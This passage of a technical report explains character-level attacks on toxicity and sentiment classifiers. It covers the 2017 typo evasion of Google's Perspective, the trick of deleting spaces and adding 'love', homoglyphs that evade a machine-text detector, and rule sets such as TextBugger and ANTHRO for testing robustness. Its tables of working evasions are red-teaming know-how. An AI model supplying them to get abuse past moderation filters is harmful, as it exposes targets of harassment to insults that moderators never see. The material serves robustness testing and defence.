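# Character-Level Attacks on Commercial Toxicity and Sentiment Classifiers

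## What toxicity and sentiment services do, and how one was first fooled

Toxicity and sentiment classifiers are programs that score text by estimating how people would read it, such as whether they would find a comment abusive or a review favourable. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all offered such classifiers to customers over the internet. A character-level attack changes letters, punctuation, spacing or character codes so that the classifier errs but people can still read the text. For example, changing "stupid" to "st.upid" lowers the toxicity score, though a person still sees the insult. In an early demonstration in February 2017, four engineers at the University of Washington tried such an attack on Perspective, a toxicity service from Google's Jigsaw unit, one day after its public demonstration site opened.

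### Scores, thresholds and decisions

Customers use a text classification service through an API, an interface that lets their software send a text and receive scores. The service returns a score for each of its labels, usually a number between 0 and 1. AWS's *Sentiment*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, lists four labels for its Comprehend service: positive, negative, neutral and mixed. In an AWS example, the sentence "It is a beautiful day in Seattle" scores 0.998 for positive, 0.002 for neutral and almost 0 for the other two. Perspective works the same way, but its main label is toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists others, including insult, profanity and threat.

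The customer chooses a threshold and what happens to text that scores above it. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the announcement that launched Perspective, suggested that a publisher might flag high-scoring comments for its moderators, show writers the score as they type, or let readers sort by it. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how a website comment system called Talk uses the score. The default threshold is 0.8. A comment that scores higher triggers a warning, and the writer gets a chance to change it. If the new version scores below 0.8, it appears on the page as usual, but if it still scores above, it goes to a queue where a moderator accepts or rejects it.

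Sentiment services often need no explicit threshold, because the customer can classify a review as negative or positive by its highest-scoring label. This also turns a continuous score into a yes or no, so a text near the line needs only a small change to cross it. Someone trying to get an insult past Talk needs to lower its score only to 0.79, not to zero. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn in the Jigsaw paper *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold can drastically change how biased a classifier appears, which is one reason services return scores and let the customer choose the cut-off.

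Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that over 1,000 partners use Perspective, which handles almost two billion calls a day. The service will shut down at the end of 2026.

### What a toxicity score measures

Jigsaw defines toxicity as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Because this definition depends on how readers react, the only way to find out whether a comment meets it is to ask readers. For Perspective's training data, Jigsaw and its partners gathered comments from publishers and had panels of ten people rate each one on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The classifier then learned to predict the ratings from the words.

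*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) compared two ways to turn raters' opinions into training labels, using 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each judged for personal attacks by at least ten people. If seven of ten raters call a comment an attack, it can be labeled 1, for the majority verdict, or 0.7, for the share of raters who said yes. A classifier trained on majority verdicts estimates the probability that most raters would call a comment an attack, while one trained on shares estimates the fraction of raters who would. Training on shares also gave slightly better predictions, even of the majority verdict.

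The raters agreed only moderately. Wulczyn and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Other collections have fewer raters per comment. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) uses Civil Comments, a large public archive of comments from news sites, and counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. For the two thirds of those comments that have four raters, two votes are enough.

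These scores don't measure how bad a comment is. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (Noever, 2018) illustrates this with a memo in which a Twitter chief executive admitted that the company "sucked" at dealing with abuse. Perspective gave this apology 0.77, a fairly confident prediction that readers would find it toxic, and adding an exclamation mark raised the score to 0.79. A middling score means that people would disagree about whether the text is toxic, so pushing such a text across a threshold proves little. The 2017 test instead began with phrases that scored between 79% and 91%.

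### The 2017 test of Perspective

An adversarial example is a text that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier gets it wrong but people still read it the same way. How hard it is to make one depends on the tester's access to the model. In a white-box test, the tester can see the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how small changes in the model's internal representation of each part of the input would affect the score. In a black-box test, the tester can only send texts and read the output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use.

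For *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) had even less access than a customer. They used the demonstration website, where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score. The site displayed sample phrases on climate change, Brexit and the 2016 US election. On 24 February 2017, the team took nine of the toxic ones and edited the offending words by hand. They put a dot between two letters, doubled a letter, swapped two neighbouring letters or spaced a word out, then checked the new score. Separately, they negated the nine original phrases, mostly by adding "not".

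| Edit to the offending words | Original score | Score after the edit | Score when negated instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot → idiiot | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| stupid → st.upid | 86% | 2% | 74% |
| idiots, uneducated → i.diots, un.educated | 90% | 15% | 83% |
| idiots, nationalists, lies → idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 80% | 17% | 74% |
| stupid, ignorant → st.upid, ig.norant | 91% | 11% | 84% |
| stupid → stuipd | 89% | 17% | 83% |
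| idiots → id.iots | 90% | 12% | 81% |
| moron → mo.ron | 80% | 13% | 65% |
| Screw → S c r e w | 79% | 17% | 68% |

The edits cut the average score from 85% to 14%. In four of the nine phrases, the only edit was a single added character. At Talk's default threshold of 0.8, six of the original phrases would have triggered a warning, but none of the edited ones would have. The team says it varied the type of error for illustration and did not search for the edit that lowered each score most, so an attacker could have reached lower scores.

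Negation lowered the score by only about nine points on average across the nine phrases. For example, "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89% and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. Adding "not" changes the wording, so it isn't a character-level attack, but the negated phrases are a useful comparison for the edited insults. The negated phrases were harmless on their face, yet all of them scored at least 65%, while no edited insult scored above 20%. No threshold could therefore have sorted these eighteen texts correctly. A customer who lowered the cut-off far enough to catch "st.upid" would have flagged all nine harmless phrases, and presumably a large share of all other text.

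Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that a misspelling that lowered the score in one sentence was likely to lower it in others. An attacker could therefore build a dictionary with a working variant for every insult instead of starting afresh with each comment. Even without a dictionary, trial and error takes little effort, and a system like Talk helps by warning the writer that the first version scored too high and inviting another.

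The team also found that most misspelt and random words scored 34%, which suggests that the model could not tell them apart. "Genderqueer" received the same score in a list that the news site Quartz published in 2017, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database. This may be coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the word was so rare in the training comments that the model treated it like gibberish.

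### What nine phrases can show

The study's nine examples show that the weakness existed, though two or three would have been enough. Perspective was live, its makers had chosen the original phrases, and anyone could have entered the edited versions and seen the same results.

Nine successes out of nine do not establish how often such edits work. Even if the nine phrases were a random sample of toxic comments, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of about 72% (0.72 to the ninth power is roughly 0.05). But the phrases were far from a random sample. They were short, and most relied on one or two blunt insults. Disguising a word should matter most in text like this. A long comment that is hostile throughout would probably give the classifier more evidence of toxicity.

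The larger gap is that the paper doesn't report how many attempts failed. Its attacker tries different edits until one succeeds, and the table lists the successes. Hosseini and colleagues say that Perspective was "somewhat robust" to phrases whose toxic words they had modified at random, but they give no numbers. So some edits failed, perhaps many, and a reader cannot tell whether "st.upid" was the first edit they tried or the tenth. They also didn't ask independent readers whether the edited phrases were still as insulting. "Idiiot" clearly is, but more heavily edited words might not be.

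The scores also come from one version of one service on one day, so they are not evidence about Perspective's later models or other companies' products.

### Jigsaw's response

Jigsaw did not dispute the result. CJ Adams, the product manager for Perspective, gave Ars Technica a statement that Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017) reprints in full. Adams called it "great to see research like this", invited academics to collaborate, and agreed with the researchers that the system, still at a very early stage, could detect only patterns similar to toxicity "it has seen before". Adams added that users could submit corrections, which Jigsaw would use to improve the model. Hosseini and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker could exploit this feedback channel by submitting false corrections to teach the model to pass certain phrases.

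In the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*, Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, called such problems typical of language processing and expected Jigsaw to start adding adversarial examples to its training data. The Washington team had also proposed this, along with spell-checking and temporary blocks on suspicious users. Five years later, *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022), Jigsaw's account of a rebuilt model, described deliberate misspelling as a common way to get past toxicity classifiers and called work on the problem ongoing.

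Jigsaw's advice to customers was more cautious than some of the coverage implied. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised on its web page against using the service for automated moderation, saying the models made too many errors. It preferred uses in which a person makes the decision, such as helping moderators choose what to review.

### Who bears the errors

That advice protects against scores that are too high much better than scores that are too low. A moderator can review a harmless comment that scores too high and let it through after some delay. But no moderator sees an abusive comment that scores too low unless the site reviews everything or a reader complains, so the comment goes straight to the person it is about.

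Missed detections therefore harm the targets of abuse. Wulczyn and colleagues cite a Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 54% of people who had experienced harassment on a project said they took part in it less afterwards. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, adds that when the missed abuse falls mainly on particular groups, such as LGBTQIA+ people, it deepens their exclusion and can drive them off a platform. Character-level changes make this worse because the people most likely to bother with "id.iots" are those who mean the insult and have already had a comment blocked, so the misses are concentrated among persistent abusers.

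False alarms affect people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who writes "It's not stupid and wrong" may well be defending another commenter, but on a site with Talk's default settings, the software would have prompted that person to reconsider. Borkan and colleagues describe how false alarms can affect whole groups. The names of frequently attacked groups, including "gay" and "muslim", appear so often in abusive comments that toxicity models come to associate those words with abuse. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services flagged counter-speech, in which people answer hate and often have to repeat its vocabulary.

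The stakes are usually lower with sentiment services, and the victims are harder to see. If a service classifies a complaint with a few odd spellings as praise, the seller misses a fault in the product and later buyers see a rating that is too high. An honest seller loses sales if the service classifies praise as a complaint.

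## Why a misspelt or split word changes the score

Before a classifier scores a review such as "The plot is terrible", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, or single characters or bytes. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers learned in training, and calculates the score from those vectors. It doesn't receive the individual letters unless the tokens are single characters or bytes. If someone types "terible" instead, how much the word still contributes to a negative score depends on which tokens the tokenizer produces.

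### One missing letter in three kinds of model

A word-based model has a fixed list of words and one vector for each. The list includes "terrible", which training has tied closely to bad reviews, but probably not "terible". *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), a study of attacks on commercial classifiers, points out that such a list is tiny compared with the number of possible letter strings. There are about eight billion (26⁷) strings as long as "terible". The model gives every out-of-vocabulary word the same "unknown" vector, so it can't distinguish "terible" from "xqzvbnm", and the review now amounts to "The plot is [something]". This would also explain why most misspelt and random words scored 34% in the 2017 test of Perspective.

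The unknown token isn't necessarily neutral, because it picks up associations in training like any other token. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, found an example while testing hate-speech classifiers. One model seemed unusually good at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones, because it labelled 89% of the merely offensive tweets as non-hateful, while four others labelled between 23% and 40% that way. It did so because its vocabulary was small. On average, over 40% of the words in each tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and in training it had learned to associate the unknown token with harmless text. In a model like this, a misspelling removes evidence of abuse and also adds evidence that the text is harmless.

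Most newer models use word pieces. The vocabulary holds common words whole, and the tokenizer splits rarer ones into fragments. This works well when the fragments keep the word's meaning, as when BERT, a language model from Google, splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s". But the fragments of a misspelt word are often unrelated to the original. "Terible" might become "ter" and "ible", neither of which has much to do with the meaning of "terrible".

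*Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) and *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) show the output of BERT's tokenizer for several misspellings. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) does the same for newer tokenizers.

| Intended word | Misspelling | Tokenizer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| nature | natuee | BERT | nat / ue / e |
| inspire | inspird | BERT | ins / pi / rd |
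| robustness | robustnesss | BERT | robust / ness / s |
| doctor | doctro | Multilingual BERT | doc / tro |
| doctor | doctro | GPT-4o | doct / ro |
| doctor | doctro | Llama 3.2 | do / ct / ro |
| doctor | doctro | ByT5 (bytes) | d / o / c / t / r / o |

The extra "s" in "robustnesss" does little harm because the informative piece comes first and stays whole. "Inspird" loses everything recognisable.

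The damage also depends on which word has the typo. Sun and colleagues used gradients to find the most influential word in each of a set of film-review sentences, then put one plausible keyboard error in it. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.9% to about 70%. Accuracy was 86.1% when the same kind of error was in a random word and 91.7% when it was in the least influential word. A tester who misspells words at random will therefore find a classifier much more robust than an attacker would.

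Random errors can still greatly reduce a classifier's performance if there are enough of them. Kumar and colleagues replaced random characters in film reviews with their neighbours on the keyboard. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of relevant texts a classifier catches with the share of its detections that are correct. With 5% of characters wrong, which would misspell more than a fifth of five-letter words, BERT's F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.79. With 10% wrong, it fell to 0.62.

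Even so, poor fragments seem to be better than none. Kumar and colleagues also gave BERT a tokenizer that kept words whole, so that every misspelling became the unknown token. On a test of sentence similarity with 10% of characters wrong, the whole-word version scored 0.41 and the word-piece version 0.65. The comparison somewhat favours word pieces, since BERT was originally trained with them and scored higher with them on clean text too (0.89 against 0.69). *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019) suggests that pieces might help because an informative fragment may remain when a typo or a missing space spoils a word.

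A byte-based model receives "terible" as the same sequence as "terrible" with one byte missing. Older character-based models count short runs of letters, and four of the six three-letter runs in "terrible" survive the misspelling (ter, rib, ibl and ble). Keeping most of the input intact when a word is misspelt is the appeal of the byte-level design that Jigsaw later chose for Perspective.

Byte-based models have less of an advantage in practice than one might expect. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenizers, then tested them on clean and altered versions of simple multiple-choice questions. With English typos, scanning errors, missing spaces and similar noise, the byte-based model lost 14% of its accuracy, against an average of 15% for all fourteen. The model using TokenMonster, a tokenizer designed to cut the same word in the same way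 wherever it appears, lost the least, at 10%. The byte-based model did best on ordinary English spelling and grammar mistakes, losing 4% against an average of 11%. Because the models were tested on answering questions and not on scoring toxicity, the figures are better evidence about tokenizers than about any particular service.

### Spaces, capitals and unusual characters

Most tokenizers first split text at spaces, so "ter rible" becomes two words, and a word-based model has probably learned neither. BERT's tokenizer also splits at punctuation, so it would split "st.upid" into "st", a full stop and "upid". GPT-2's tokenizer separates letters from digits as well, which breaks up "terr1ble" in the same way.

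Removing spaces merges words instead of splitting them. A word-based model receives "Theplotisterrible" as a single unknown word, so it loses the whole review. A word-piece model will find some fragments in it, perhaps even "terrible", but it may split the text in the wrong places. Every letter is still in its original order, so a reader can work out where the words begin and end, but the tokenizer needs spaces to find those boundaries.

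Capitals matter only if the model is case-sensitive. Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello", so such a model must learn from examples that the two mean nearly the same thing. "TERRIBLE" is rarer in training text than "terrible", so the tokenizer is more likely to break it into pieces. A human reader takes the capitals as emphasis. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, capitalised text reduced the models' accuracy by 14% on average, and one model's by 32%. TokenMonster, which converts text to lower case, lost no accuracy. Converting to lower case also protected the BERT version that Kumar and Sun used, but it discards any information the capitals carried.

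Computers store each character as a numeric code, and characters that look alike can have different codes. If someone replaces the first "e" in "terrible" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, the word looks the same on screen, but it is no longer in the tokenizer's vocabulary. A byte-based model is affected too, because the Latin letter takes one byte and the Cyrillic one takes two. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested these lookalike characters, called homoglyphs, on a classifier that detects machine-written text. When they replaced 20% of characters, 41% of the texts escaped detection.

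A standard clean-up called NFKC normalisation made no difference to that result, because it leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged. It does convert decorative characters, such as letters in circles or in imitation handwriting, to plain ones. In the *TokSuite* tests, the one model whose tokenizer applies NFKC lost only 9% of its accuracy on decorative text, while the other thirteen lost between 58% and 67%.

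### Removing spaces and adding "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues compared five word-based and two character-based hate-speech classifiers, which they rebuilt from earlier research. They altered only the hateful texts in each test set. In one test they split each content word in two at a random point, and in another they deleted all the spaces. They then repeated both tests after adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered texts that keep their original labels. The table gives F1 for the hateful class. CNN+GRU and LSTM are types of neural network, and the CNN+GRU rows differ in their training data.

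| Model | Original | Words split | Words split, retrained | Spaces removed | Spaces removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Characters, neural network | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Words, CNN+GRU (1) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Words, CNN+GRU (2) | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Words, CNN+GRU (3) | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
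| Words, LSTM | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Splitting words had no effect on the character-based models. Deleting spaces made them perform worse, probably because character sequences that include a space mark where words begin and end, and these sequences all disappear. Deleting spaces made the word-based models fail completely.

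Swapping two inner letters of a word, the study's version of a typo, had an intermediate effect. It cut the character-based models to 0.60 and 0.55 and the word-based ones to between 0.23 and 0.40.

The team's strongest attack deleted the spaces and then added the word "love". Once a word-based model has received a whole comment as one unknown token, its verdict depends on whatever that token happens to suggest, and a single friendly word settles the matter. All five word-based models fell to 0.01 or lower. The character-based ones fell to 0.52 and 0.55, hardly worse than from deleting spaces alone. (Adding a word goes beyond a character-level change, so a tester should count this attack separately.)

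They also retested Perspective on the nine phrases from 2017. Jigsaw had evidently updated the model, since the old edits now averaged 72% instead of 14%, and "idiiot" scored 94%. But when they removed the spaces and added "love" at the end, all nine phrases scored 37% or less. Eight of them scored either 35% or 37%, although the insults and the original scores varied. This would be expected if the 2018 model got almost no information from the joined-up text and was in effect scoring an unknown word followed by "love".

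These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current service would score the same texts. The retraining columns are still useful because they help separate two causes of failure.

### Lost words and unfamiliar texts

In some cases the model cannot recover the word because the tokenizer has discarded the information needed to identify it. In other cases the tokens still contain that information, but the model was trained on too few altered texts to use it. More training on altered texts can fix the second problem but does little for the first.

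When spaces were deleted, retraining restored the character-based models' original performance, so the text still contained the evidence they needed. Retraining couldn't help the word-based models, because deleting the spaces turns each comment into a single new "word" that will almost never occur again. When words were split instead, retraining added the common fragments to their vocabulary and recovered most of the lost performance.

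Large language models can often recover a word from its pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for where this happens inside Meta's Llama 2. They found that information from the earlier pieces of a word first moves to the last piece, and the model's middle layers then retrieve a representation of the whole word. To measure how often this works, they forced the tokenizer to split correctly spelt words in unusual places, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At the best layer, the internal representation matched the original word more than 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for words with a typo.

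*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) also distinguishes between splitting an unchanged text into different tokens and changing the text itself. The gap in Kaplan's results suggests that wrong letters do harm beyond the fragmentation they cause. The 40% is probably pessimistic for today's models. It comes from a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, and 66% of the misspelt words matched at some layer, though not necessarily the best one.

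Larger models handle typos better. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, using only definitions that each model had got right. They then inserted one character into the most important word of each definition, so that "young" might become "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg". Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but only to 95% for the 27-billion-parameter version. They also found evidence that the models repair typos partly from the wider context. If so, "terible" should be easier to recover in a full review than alone.

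Altıntaş and colleagues compared models with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters and found that the larger ones were little more robust, except on typos and similar noise. Putting a space between all the letters, as in "t e r r i b l e", made the fourteen models lose 64% of their accuracy on average. The byte-based model lost 69%, probably because people rarely write this way and it had little chance to learn from such text. Lost information can't explain that result, since the model received every letter intact and in order.

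This suggests two kinds of remedy. A developer can train the model on more varied tokens. *StochasTok* (Sims and Foster, 2025) split tokens at random during training, which improved performance on tasks such as counting letters. The developer can also change the model's input by using a different tokenizer or cleaning the text first.

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) point out in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* that swapping two letters changes each word's fragments differently, so what a model learns from one misspelling may not carry over to another.

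Replacing the altered word with gibberish can hint at why the score changed, even for a customer who can't retrain the service. If "The plot is terible" scores the same as "The plot is xqzvbnm", the service probably doesn't recognize the misspelling.

### Why people can still read the text

People recognise words without checking the exact order of the letters. In *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, Mirault and Grainger (2021) showed people road signs in a driving simulation and asked whether each was a real word. People found it harder to reject "Hihgway", which swaps two letters of "highway", than "Hifpway", which replaces the same two letters. The swapped version evidently still brings "highway" to mind.

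Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) found in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* that people read more slowly when the letters within words are jumbled, contrary to a popular internet text which claims that the order of the inner letters doesn't matter at all. According to a blog post on *jumbled letters* that gives their figures, people read normal text at 255 words a minute. This fell to 227 with letters jumbled in the middle of words, 189 at the end and 163 at the start. A scientist at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge writes that the 11% slowdown from jumbling the middle letters is small, and that people often don't notice such misspellings.

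People may be especially likely to miss the typos that matter most to a classifier. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. When a sentence had one typo, they noticed it in about 16 sentences out of 100 if it was in the word that most influenced BERT, compared with 20 if it was in the least influential word. With five typos per sentence, the figures were 19 and 41. The least influential words were often very common ones like "it", where a typo stands out.

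People may find an altered insult less insulting even if they can still read it. Kurita and colleagues tested this by having ten people rate 200 comments, with each person seeing either the original or an altered version of a comment. The alterations included scrambled letters, homoglyphs and repeated harmless phrases. Raters found the original more toxic in only 14% of cases, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The same alterations reduced a BERT-based classifier's detection rate for toxic comments from 91% to 60%.

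Readers find missing spaces harder than swapped letters. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019), in *Reading without spaces*, put the usual slowdown from removing spaces at 40–70%, and *Effects of Spacing on Sentence Reading in Chinese* gives 30–50% for English. Mirault and colleagues also had French speakers read seven-word sentences and then asked them whether a particular word had appeared. The readers answered correctly 98.5% of the time with normal spacing and 89.8% without spaces. Swapped letters also slowed them more when spaces were missing, adding 83 milliseconds to the time spent on each altered word, compared with 67 in spaced text.

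Text becomes unreadable gradually. "Theplotisterrible" is easy to read, but few people would finish a long paragraph written that way, and an insult partly fails if its target stops reading. Some edits also fail because they produce a different word. Kurita and colleagues give the example of "duck", which may be a disguised swear word or the bird, and a reader can tell which only from the rest of the sentence.

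## Choosing the spelling and spacing changes to test

An eight-letter word has more than 400 misspellings that are a single typo away, so testers can try only some of them, and the results depend largely on which ones they choose. A classifier may handle swapped letters well but still miss "st.upid", so a test that used only swaps would make it look safe.

### The main kinds of change

The table shows each kind of change applied to the word "terrible". The last column gives a possible reason for writing the word that way, because a test should include the changes a service's users are likely to make.

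| Change | Example | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | terrtible | Typing slip |
| Deleted letter | terible | Typing slip, poor spelling, shortening |
| Swapped letters | terrilbe | Fast typing |
| Repeated letters | terrrrible | Emphasis |
| Neighbouring key | terrivle | Typing slip |
| Look-alike character | terr1ble | Disguise, style |
| Punctuation inside the word | ter.rible | Disguise, emphasis |
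| Masking with an asterisk | terr*ble | Politeness, disguise |
| Space inside the word | ter rible | Disguise, typing slip |
| Respelling by sound | terribul | Disguise, humour, poor spelling |
| Invisible or reordering characters | terrible (looks the same on screen) | Disguise, formatting copied from elsewhere |

These kinds of change overlap, since a full stop or a space added inside a word is also an inserted character. They still need separate tests because many tokenizers split text at spaces and punctuation.

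The tester should discard any change that produces a different word, as when a neighbouring-key rule turns "good" into "food". If the classifier then no longer labels the review positive, that is not an error.

The changes to test also depend on the language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of hate-speech tests in ten languages, has separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin because rules made for the Latin alphabet don't apply to them. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) uses its own five categories of change for Korean.

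### Rules that researchers invent

One way to choose the changes is to write rules for a program to apply. TextBugger, the attack Li and colleagues built to test commercial classifiers, uses five such rules.

| Edit type | Rule | Example for "foolish" |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Put a space inside a word of fewer than six characters | f oolish |
| Delete | Remove any letter except the first and last | folish |
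| Swap | Exchange two adjacent inner letters in a word of more than four letters | fooilsh |
| Substitute a character | Use a look-alike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Substitute a word | Use one of the five nearest words in a model of word meaning | silly |

The fifth type replaces the whole word, so it isn't a character-level change. TextBugger tries all five on each word and keeps whichever lowers the correct label's score most. A tester who wants to measure resistance to misspelling should switch the fifth off, or the success rate will combine weakness to misspelling with weakness to word replacement.

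Li and colleagues add spaces only to short words because a long word may split into two real ones, as "forgotten" does into "forgot ten". But their examples split the seven-letter words "foolish", "awfully" and "cliches", so the length limit in a given copy of the software is worth checking.

The limit on swaps is more of a problem for sentiment tests because many opinion words are short. It rules out "bad", "best", "love", "hate" and "not". Gröndahl and colleagues also left the first and last letters alone, but their rule accepts four-letter words, so it could turn "best" into "bset".

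Anyone can repeat a test that changes spellings by rule, and the program can alter any word without first finding someone who has misspelt it. Some rules need no knowledge of the language. VIPER, the attack in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), replaces letters with ones that look similar. It substantially reduced the performance of several language models but affected people mildly or not at all. However, a rule can fill a test with spellings that nobody would write.

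### Changes that people write

Testers can instead collect altered words from real messages. For *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) drew 2,000 messages at random from four collections: English hate speech from Twitter, text-message spam reported on a British forum, comments from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive or sexual sentences from the Chinese internet. Three annotators judged whether each message was toxic and whether the writer had deliberately altered it to get past moderation. They counted malicious advertising and pornography as toxic. By majority vote, they judged 1,476 messages toxic and 121 of those deliberately altered.

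Wang and colleagues sorted the alterations into eleven types. The shares add up to 119%, presumably because some messages contained more than one type.

| Type | Example | Share of the 121 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling by sound | night → nite | 36.4% |
| Abbreviation | as soon as possible → ASAP | 15.7% |
| Switching language | hello → hola | 14.9% |
| Noise characters | hello → h**elll*o | 13.2% |
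| Visual substitution | l → 1 | 12.3% |
| Masking | hello → h*llo | 7.4% |
| Splitting a word | hello → hell o | 6.6% |
| Splitting a character | W → VV | 5.0% |
| Swapping letters | weather → waether | 4.1% |
| Harmless text around the message | an advert inside a sports report | 2.5% |
| Merging characters | earn → eam | 0.8% |

Abbreviation, switching language and surrounding a message with harmless text change more than characters, so they belong in a different test. Respelling by sound is by far the most common of the remaining changes, but TextBugger has no rule for it. Swapped letters, which invented rule sets usually include, appeared in only about five messages.

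These shares are rough estimates at best. With 121 messages, the 95% confidence intervals are about 28% to 46% for respelling by sound and about 1% to 9% for swaps. The figures also pool English with Chinese, in which many characters share a pronunciation, so respelling by sound may well be less common in English alone. The annotators had to guess each writer's intentions, and people often abbreviate just to save time. The annotators would also have had trouble noticing a good homoglyph or an invisible character, so the absence of invisible characters from the table is only weak evidence that people rarely use them.

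Splitting a word can also leave a mild swear word, as in "hell o", which could raise the toxicity score instead of lowering it. A test set should keep such cases if people really write them, but the tester needs to know about them when reading the results.

### Finding variants by sound

Reading messages by hand reveals types of change but yields few actual spellings. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, automated the search with ANTHRO, which extracted more than 600,000 human-written variants from over 18 million texts in nine collections, including hateful comments, rumours on Twitter and sensitive search queries.

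ANTHRO starts from Soundex, an old code for matching surnames by sound. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels, and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar-sounding consonants sharing a digit. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Soundex is too crude for online text because it doesn't treat "0" as an "o" and it gives "terrible" and "trouble" the same code, T614. Le and colleagues therefore made a version that treats characters as the letters they resemble and can keep the first two letters of a word instead of one, which separates "terrible" from "trouble".

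The program assigns a code to every distinct word in the collection and groups the words that share a code. To find variants of a word, it searches that word's group for words within a chosen edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into the other. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" share a code and are two insertions apart, so the program finds the variant only if the limit is at least two. Swapping two letters also counts as two edits. A higher limit finds more variants but also more unrelated words.

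ANTHRO works only on English, and it can still include different words that sound alike as false variants. Most of the 18 million texts are harmless, so it also collected non-abusive spellings such as "Hi-Larious", which are useful for testing sentiment.

### Do people write the spellings that rules produce?

Le and colleagues checked this by generating every variant each method could make of a set of offensive words, then looking for those variants in real comments. For five very common words, they counted a variant as found if at least 50 people had used it on Reddit. For a list of more than 3,000 words, they searched 34 million comments on news sites. They describe DeepWordBug, another rule-based attack, as using homoglyphs.

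| Method | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |

ANTHRO was bound to do well because people had written all its variants somewhere, so its score is more useful as a benchmark. Yet 44% of those variants didn't appear in 34 million news comments, which shows that a spelling's absence from one collection doesn't prove that nobody uses it. TextBugger's 7.1% is still very low compared with ANTHRO's 56%.

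TextBugger compares better with ANTHRO by count than by percentage. It produced about 11,000 spellings that occur in the news comments, against ANTHRO's 16,000, but it also produced 141,000 that do not. A tester with a large archive of comments could therefore generate variants by rule and keep only those that appear in the archive. This would combine the wide coverage of rules with some assurance that people use the spellings.

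Le and colleagues also asked crowdworkers and professional annotators to compare texts altered by ANTHRO and TextBugger. The participants judged that ANTHRO's texts preserved the meaning better and were more likely to have been written by a person. For example, ANTHRO changed "failure" to "faiilure", while TextBugger changed it to "faioure". ANTHRO changed "garbage" to "gaarbage", while TextBugger deleted a letter and produced a different word, "garage".

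Realism matters less when testing whether a determined attacker could evade the classifier at all, because someone who wants to post an insult can invent a new spelling. Observed variants are better for estimating how much a site will miss in ordinary use, while invented ones can expose weaknesses that people haven't found yet.

### Ready-made collections

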